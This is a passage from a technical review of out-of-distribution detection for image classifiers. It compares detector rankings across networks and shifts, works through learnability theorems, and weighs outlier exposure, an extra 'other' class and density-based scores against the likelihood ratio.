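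NNGuide, which multiplies confidence by similarity to stored training images, also uses cosines, so part of its success may come from ignoring feature length. To separate this effect from that of combining scores, someone would have to normalise the features in both versions of a detector and add logits to only one.

### Rankings change with the network and the shift

In a benchmark first posted in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch in three ways, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. They used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the ID data and sorted the sets into near, mid and far groups.

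Their main measure was the risk of accepting a bad input, averaged over all thresholds. They compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so a score couldn't gain by accepting misclassified ID images. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The table lists the most prominent of these scores.

| Shift | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
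|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No dominant type; leaders include ViM, NNGuide, maximum logit and normalised Mahalanobis distance |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

CTM compares an input's features with those typical of a class, and fDBD measures the distance from the input's features to the boundaries between classes. Reconstruction error is the difference between the features and an approximation of them that uses only the main patterns in the ID data. pNML is computed from the classifier's outputs.

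Hybrids appear often in the table, but none leads throughout. ViM was competitive on the transformer but not among the main leaders on VGG-13. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, ViM tied for first with its residual alone on the transformer's far group, so adding the logits made no detectable difference there. NCI, a newer score that combines the length of the features with their alignment to the classifier's weights, led less consistently on VGG-13 than CTM or plain energy.

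The training method also mattered. One of the three methods, Deep Gamblers, lets the classifier assign some probability to abstaining instead of to a label. Training with it brought Mahalanobis distance and the residual into the leading group for far shifts on VGG-13, where CTM and fDBD otherwise dominated. This fits the earlier comparison of 56 ResNet-50 networks, in which the pairing of network and detector mattered more than either alone.

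Such rankings depend heavily on the dataset. Normalised Mahalanobis distance, for example, beat the ordinary version in 93% of the VGG-13 comparisons but rarely reached the leading group on these small-image datasets. In an additional test on ImageNet models, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the ordinary version was best in 6%.

#### Choosing a detector without OOD data

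Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its training features. They measured, among other things, how tightly each class's features cluster and how closely the classifier's weights line up with the class means. The correlations between differences in this geometry and differences in detector rankings ranged from 0.37 to 0.70.

A predictor fitted on VGG-13 networks produced a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks. CTM was the strongest single score to use everywhere, but the best score on the shortlist came closer to the best of all 22. Its shortfall was 55% smaller than CTM's for near shifts and 80% smaller for far ones.

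That result overstates what a developer would gain. The shortlists contained about eight scores, and the test counted only the best one, which a developer without OOD data couldn't identify. On 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists of the same size did about as well.

### When does combining help?

A simple model shows what a hybrid needs. Suppose a distance score and a logit-based score both follow N(0,1) on ID inputs. On OOD inputs their means rise by *a* and *b*, their standard deviations stay at 1, and their correlation is ρ for both kinds of input. If the detector adds them with weights *u* and *v*, the separation between ID and OOD inputs, in standard deviations, is

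$$d=\frac{ua+vb}{\sqrt{u^2+v^2+2\rho uv}}$$

and FPR@95 is Φ(1.645 − d). The table compares the distance score alone with an equally weighted sum.

| Rise in distance score | Rise in logit-based score | Correlation | FPR@95, distance alone | FPR@95, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 36% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 36% | 32% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 59% |

Adding the logit-based and feature-based scores removes two thirds of the missed detections when both are informative and make different errors, but few when they tend to make the same errors. If the logit-based score doesn't respond to the new inputs at all, adding it makes the detector considerably worse.

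#### Tuning on the wrong novelties

Different weights could improve detection in the last case, but a developer needs OOD data to find them. Suppose the validation images are textures that raise the distance score by 3 and leave the logit-based score unchanged. If the scores are independent, putting all the weight on distance works best and gives an FPR@95 of 9%. If the deployed system then receives images of plants that raise only the logit-based score by 3, the tuned detector accepts 95% of them. With equal weights, it would have accepted 32% of the textures and 32% of the plants.

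The best weights for one OOD set can therefore be the worst for another. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they varied ViM's scaling constant. They set the constant from ID data alone, so it isn't fitted to a particular OOD set, but this can't guarantee a good balance. They also warn against tuning on the same ID images used for the final test, because that can make the detector look better than it is.

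Choosing among finished detectors is also a form of tuning. Picking the best of the eleven detectors for each classifier after seeing the NINCO results would give an average FPR@95 of 50.6%, compared with 54.7% when relative Mahalanobis distance is used for every classifier. A fair test of a hybrid would choose the detector and its weights on some OOD sets and report results on others.

#### What averages leave out

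ViM's FPR@95 on the BiT network averages 41%, but it ranges from 5% on Textures to 62% on ImageNet-O. Adding more sets like Textures would improve the average without changing the detector. Grouping can also hide differences. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier merged their mid and far groups for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for the lead. When the groups were separated, kernel PCA reconstruction error led on mid shifts, and the residual and ViM led on far ones.

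Even on a well-made test set, an average can hide a serious failure. The best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained ViT, accepted 27.5% of NINCO on average but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the donuts, although people would find it much easier to tell donuts from the known class "bagel" than fur seals from sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the results for every new class alongside the average, so that developers can check the kinds of input that matter to them.

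## What information could correct the mismatch?

Larger backbones and hybrid scores still leave a detector to infer what is new from ID data alone. The quantity it should estimate is p(OOD | x), the probability that an input is OOD. Bayes' rule can express it as odds, with π again standing for the share of incoming inputs that are OOD:

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

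The second factor is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an image is 20 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution. The probability that it is OOD is 17% if 1% of inputs are OOD, and 98% if 70% are. A 70% share is plausible, since Fort and colleagues note that 60 to 80% of the sequences in real bacterial samples can come from unknown classes.

The share π is the same for every input, so it affects where to put the threshold but not how to rank the inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking by the likelihood ratio detects the most OOD inputs at any false-alarm rate.

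ID data provide information only about the denominator of that ratio. Suppose ID inputs follow N(0,1). If OOD inputs follow N(2,1), the ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, so the detector should flag large values of *x*, and its AUROC is 0.921. If OOD inputs follow N(−2,1) instead, the detector should flag small values, and the one that flags large values has an AUROC of 0.079. The ID training data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which values to flag.

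*GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem that for any detector and any ID distribution, some OOD distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. This is because a useful detector has to accept some inputs, and if all the OOD inputs are among those, it misses every one.

### What learnability theory proves

That theorem lets an adversary choose the OOD distribution after seeing the detector. It would be more useful to know which restrictions on the OOD data make detection possible. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) look for such restrictions in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They start from a set of possible cases, each pairing an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable over that set if a single algorithm, trained only on ID data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every case as its training set grows.

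#### When the two distributions overlap

Their first negative result concerns inputs that could come from either distribution. Suppose ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs are uniform between 1 and 3. Half of each group falls between 1 and 2, where the two can't be distinguished. The best detector accepts this overlap if 20% of inputs are OOD and rejects it if 80% are, with an error of 10% in either case. But ID data doesn't show what share of inputs will be OOD, so an algorithm trained only on ID data can't choose between the two detectors. If it accepts the overlap in both cases, its error in the second is 40%, and more ID data won't reduce it.

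This example depends on not knowing π. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the paper, proves similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on π. In the normal-distribution example above, suppose OOD inputs might follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1). The best ranking for each case has an AUROC of 0.921, but no single ranking can average more than 0.855 over the two. Any algorithm must therefore fall at least 0.066 short of the best AUROC in at least one case, however much ID data it has.

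#### When they don't overlap

A detector can also fail when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and a random half are ID and the rest are OOD. A detector that has seen 1,000 ID examples can safely accept those, but it has no basis for judging the other 999,000.

If the number of possible inputs is finite, a detector could eventually memorise all the ID ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping cases only if this condition holds. Digital images technically meet it, but the number of possible 224 by 224 pixel colour images has more than 360,000 digits.

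One of their theorems offers some support for larger models. With one known class and finitely many inputs, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping cases only if the network can represent almost every way of dividing the inputs into ID and OOD. The network therefore needs that capacity in this setting, but it also needs enough ID data to choose the right division.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result, which Fang and colleagues had proved for detectors of limited flexibility, to detectors of any kind. It also disproves the earlier paper's conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a perfect detector exists within a set simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

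#### Assumptions that make detection possible

The 2025 paper also has more positive results, partly because it uses two definitions of success. Under uniform learnability, a fixed number of training examples is enough to reach a given accuracy in every allowed case. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always reaches that accuracy with enough examples, but the number it needs can depend on the ID distribution. The rows below all assume that ID and OOD inputs don't overlap.

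| Further assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID or the OOD density can't change too abruptly | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID region is convex, so it has no holes or dents | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
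| The ID region is convex and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The detector for the second row can accept everything within a distance τ of a training example if no OOD input lies within τ of any ID input. It then never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows.

The guarantee can require an enormous training set, though. Suppose the ID inputs fill a ball of radius 2τ in a 500-dimensional feature space. Each training example covers a ball of radius τ, which has 1/2⁵⁰⁰ of the volume, so covering the whole region takes more than 10¹⁵⁰ examples. Real features vary along far fewer than 500 directions, which reduces the number of examples needed, but the theorem doesn't quantify the reduction.

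A known gap is also an assumption about OOD data, and it is least plausible for near-OOD inputs such as the weasel-like tayra. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of near-OOD detection open. The third row of the table gives a partial answer. The ID density must be zero wherever OOD inputs occur, and if it can't change abruptly, it must also be low nearby. A detector can then estimate the density and accept only regions where it is clearly above zero. The convexity assumption is harder to defend for a classifier with several classes, because a convex region that contains the cats and the dogs also contains everything between them, including the fox.

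Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have some of these helpful properties, and because benchmarks test average cases rather than the worst ones. This partly conflicts with Li and colleagues' view that detection isn't fundamentally difficult and that current methods answer the wrong question. They are right that a dog is easy to tell from a truck, but the theorems apply to every method trained only on ID data, including one designed to answer the right question. A person recognises the dog partly because they have seen dogs before, and a training set of cars and trucks doesn't contain that information.

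### Training on outliers

The most direct way to supply that information is to collect examples of things outside the known classes. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, a developer trains the classifier on labelled ID images and on a second collection of outliers. The loss has one term for each:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

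Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, *u* gives the *K* known classes equal probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is 2.30 if the network spreads its probability evenly, and 6.12 if it gives one class 99% and splits the rest equally among the others. Training therefore pushes the network to be uncertain about outliers, so that MSP can detect them.

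#### What the loss teaches the network

If a network minimised this loss perfectly, its probability for class *k* would be

$$p_k(x)=\frac{p(k\mid x,\text{ID})+\alpha r(x)/K}{1+\alpha r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{outliers})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

The confidence now depends on a likelihood ratio, *r*, which an ordinary classifier does not estimate. With ten classes and α = 0.5, an image with one clear label gets a confidence of 100% if *r* is 0, 55% if *r* is 2 and 18% if *r* is 20.

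But the confidence still depends partly on label uncertainty. A familiar image with two equally good labels gets 50% confidence even if *r* is 0, so MSP ranks it as more OOD than the clearly labelled image with a ratio of 2. Outlier exposure therefore corrects only part of the mismatch. Li and colleagues make the related objection that the model remains misspecified because its only categories are the known classes.

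#### Better detection, worse generalisation

In one test of outlier exposure, a ResNet-18 was trained with CIFAR-10 as ID, α = 0.5 and outliers from TIN-597, a set Zhang and colleagues had used earlier. Each training batch had 128 ID images and 256 outliers. Compared with ordinary training, outlier exposure improved detection on five of the six semantic-shift sets: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers, Textures and Places365. It did not improve detection on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so different from natural photographs.

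The network's classification accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and by more than 10% under covariate shift. The covariate-shift tests used two other collections of the same kinds of object and CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. Better detection therefore came with worse generalisation, which matters to an operator who wants a blurred truck to be labelled as a truck.

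Li and colleagues attribute the harm to training the network to be highly uncertain on a large and varied set of images. Lower confidence can't be the whole explanation, because spreading probability more evenly doesn't by itself change which class ranks first. The outliers must also have changed the features or the boundaries between classes. The results are averages over three training runs, but they come from one small network, one outlier set and one value of α. A smaller weight, or outliers less like the corrupted images, might do less harm.

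### Adding an "other" class

A classifier can also have an extra output for everything outside the known classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "anything else". If a share ρ of the training images are outliers, the ideal probability for the extra class is

$$p_{\text{other}}(x)=\frac{\rho\,r(x)}{1-\rho+\rho\,r(x)}$$

The probability of the extra class, "other", is p(OOD | x), with the training outliers used in place of the OOD data. Unlike the confidence under outlier exposure, it doesn't depend on how hard the image is to label. An image that could be a cat or a dog, but never occurs among the outliers, gets a probability of zero for "other". Li and colleagues call the extra class the most natural way to resolve the misspecification.

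The weakness of training with an "other" class is the choice of outliers. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. It was then tested on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. Similarity between each test class and the four training classes was measured by comparing BERT's encodings of the class names.

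The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes. Measuring similarity by name may mislead for some classes, since the word "mouse" can be close to "keyboard" although the CIFAR-100 mice are animals. But hamsters and mice also look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers, so the failure isn't surprising.

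The experiment used only two outlier classes, and it doesn't show how quickly the results would improve with more. Training on more varied outliers doesn't guarantee better detection, though. Lee and Kang trained linear detectors on several OOD sets and tested them on a new one. On ImageNet, the detectors slightly beat a score that used no outliers, but they lost to it on CIFAR-100.

### When the outliers are known in advance

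The problem largely disappears if a developer knows which new classes will appear. Fort and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. They trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network that combines a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16, using the known classes and a few examples of each outlier class. They repeated the outlier examples during training to balance the classes. For a new image, the detector adds up the probabilities of all the known classes and labels the image OOD if the total is low.

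| Images per outlier class | AUROC, network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, network not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.987 | 0.887 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.929 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.957 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.977 |

Without any outlier images, Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned network reached an AUROC of 0.962. One image from each of the ten new classes raised the AUROC to 0.987, which removes about two thirds of the ranking errors. The features also matter a great deal. Without fine-tuning, even ten images per class gave a slightly lower AUROC than the fine-tuned network achieved with none.

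The same approach helped with bacterial DNA. The known classes were ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD classes were 60 kinds discovered after 2016. Ten examples of each OOD class raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.86.

In both experiments, the example outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers. The results therefore measure how well a detector recognises kinds of outlier that someone has already collected. That ability is useful when the same unfamiliar kinds of input keep appearing. The bacterial data contain 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and training on those before testing on classes discovered later would be a fairer test of unforeseen novelty.

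#### Names instead of pictures

A developer using an image-text model can supply just the names of the expected outliers. Fort and colleagues used no training images. They gave CLIP the names of the known and new classes and measured the share of the softmax probability that went to the known names. NegLabel later used this measure with much longer lists of names.

| ID and OOD data | AUROC, known names only | AUROC, with names for the outliers |
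|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.695 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.931 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.969 | 0.9995 |

The paper's introduction gives the first result as 94.8%, slightly above the value in its table. For SVHN, which contains house numbers, the only added name was "number".

Again, the names were correct. As the tests on Fi-ImageNet-1k showed, names that a language model has guessed help much less.

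### Can a density model replace the outliers?

A generative model trained on ID data estimates p(x | ID), the denominator of the likelihood ratio. It seems reasonable to flag any input to which the model assigns a low density, and no outliers are necessary. But the normal distributions above show what this leaves out. With ID inputs from N(0,1) and OOD inputs from N(2,1), the true ID density ranks inputs by their distance from 0. It treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although new inputs are far more common around 2. The AUROC is

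$$\Phi(\sqrt2)^2+\Phi(-\sqrt2)^2\approx0.855$$

compared with Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921 for the likelihood ratio. At the 95% threshold, the density accepts 48% of OOD inputs and the ratio accepts 36%.

Li and colleagues use the same distributions to show that a worse model of the ID data can be a better detector. If the model wrongly centres the ID data at −1, its density gives an AUROC of 0.919. As the centre moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches 0.921, because the model then ranks inputs from left to right exactly as the likelihood ratio does. But an equally large error in the other direction, with the centre at +1, gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A poor fit helps only if it happens to shift the model away from the OOD data, so the example isn't a reason to prefer bad density models.

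#### Density depends on how the data are written down

Density also changes with the units or coordinates of the data. Suppose a measurement *x* is uniform between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If a program stores *x*² instead, the same two measurements have densities of 5 and about 0.56, so the measurement of 0.9 looks nine times as unusual as the measurement of 0.1. A likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the new coordinates multiply its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

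The choice of categories matters in a similar way. Li and colleagues imagine an ID dataset split evenly between images of dogs and cats, with a thousand dog breeds and ten cat breeds. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned these frequencies would rate every dog as more likely to be out-of-distribution than any cat, although both are ID. The model should learn only the coarser categories "dog" and "cat" if the goal is to detect other animals.

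Their experiments with real images support the same conclusion. They trained several sizes of RealNVP, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on photographs of celebrities and tested whether it could detect CIFAR-10 images. As the models fitted the faces better, detection first improved and then got worse. They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise, using a version its developers had trained on ImageNet-1K. Scoring images by the model's training loss worked fairly well for iNaturalist but failed badly for Textures, because the model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. Those textures therefore received scores like those of familiar images.

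These failures occurred in models of pixels or compressed images. Barkley and colleagues' density-based detector worked far better on DINOv3 features than on pixels, which suggests that pretraining can supply the coarser description that density-based detection requires.

#### Typicality

One proposed fix, used by ReSCOPED, is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. For example, with 500 independent N(0,1) features, the origin has the highest density but is extremely atypical, because nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √500 ≈ 22 from it.

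Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the detector checks. If it checks the average of the features instead of the length of the feature vector, the origin looks typical, since the average is normally close to 0. A point where every feature equals 1 has the expected length, but its average is about 22 standard deviations too high. The choice of property therefore determines which kinds of novelty the detector catches.

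Another explanation is that the density estimates are inaccurate. According to Fang and colleagues' summary of a 2021 paper by Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath, the three consider it implausible that the relevant OOD inputs lie where the true ID density is high. They argue that tiny estimation errors can make detection fail even when the two distributions don't overlap. If so, better models would help, and typicality tests would address the wrong problem. The RealNVP results count against a simple version of this view, because detection got worse as the fit improved. But a better average fit to ID images doesn't guarantee a more accurate density in the regions where OOD images fall.

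#### A ratio needs a numerator

These criticisms favour the likelihood ratio, but computing one requires a stand-in for p(x | OOD). The relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues already contains one. Apart from constants, a Mahalanobis distance is minus twice the logarithm of a Gaussian density. Subtracting the distance to the overall Gaussian therefore gives

$$2\log\frac{p_0(h)}{\max_c p_c(h)}+\text{constant}$$

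where $p_c$ is the Gaussian for class *c* and $p_0$ is the Gaussian for all the training data together. The score is a likelihood ratio that treats new inputs as if they followed the overall Gaussian. This is a crude assumption, yet the score usually beat MSP on NINCO.

Plain density scoring also assumes something about OOD inputs. It ranks inputs exactly as a likelihood ratio would if OOD inputs were equally common everywhere, so density is the right score when that is true. The assumption depends on the choice of coordinates, because data that are evenly spread in *x* are not evenly spread in *x*². In the example with normal distributions, density is also the best score if half the OOD inputs follow N(2,1) and half follow N(−2,1). Li and colleagues are right that p(x | ID) alone doesn't determine the ratio, but density can still be a sensible choice for someone who has no idea where new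 inputs will fall.

### Which methods change the question?

Some of these methods estimate something closer to p(OOD | x), while others keep the original question but add an assumption that makes its answer useful.

| Method | What an ideal version would measure | When that identifies OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | How clearly one known label applies | New inputs are harder to label than familiar ones |
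| ID density | How common such inputs are in the ID data | New inputs are evenly spread in the chosen coordinates |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | A likelihood ratio against a broad Gaussian | New inputs follow that Gaussian |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | Label uncertainty mixed with a likelihood ratio | New inputs resemble the training outliers, and familiar ones have clear labels |
| "Other" class | The probability of being an outlier | New inputs resemble the training outliers |
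| Names of outliers | Similarity to known names compared with added ones | The added names fit the new inputs |

Adding an "other" class changes the question most completely, because the ideal output for that class is the probability that the input is an outlier. Relative Mahalanobis distance also changes the question, using a generic substitute for the OOD data, and outlier exposure partly changes it. ID density measures how likely the input is under the ID data instead of predicting its label, but doesn't compare this with how likely the input is under the OOD data.

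*GradPCA* instead defines OOD inputs as those outside the region where ID data occur, on the grounds that the practical goal is to find inputs the model can't label reliably. This removes p(x | OOD) from the definition, but the learnability results still apply, since a finite training set doesn't show where that region ends.

An operator can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by adding each outlier found during use to the training data, as Fort and colleagues suggest. But reviewing only the inputs that the detector flags would miss the airplanes it confidently accepts as dogs, so someone also has to check a random sample of the inputs it lets through.
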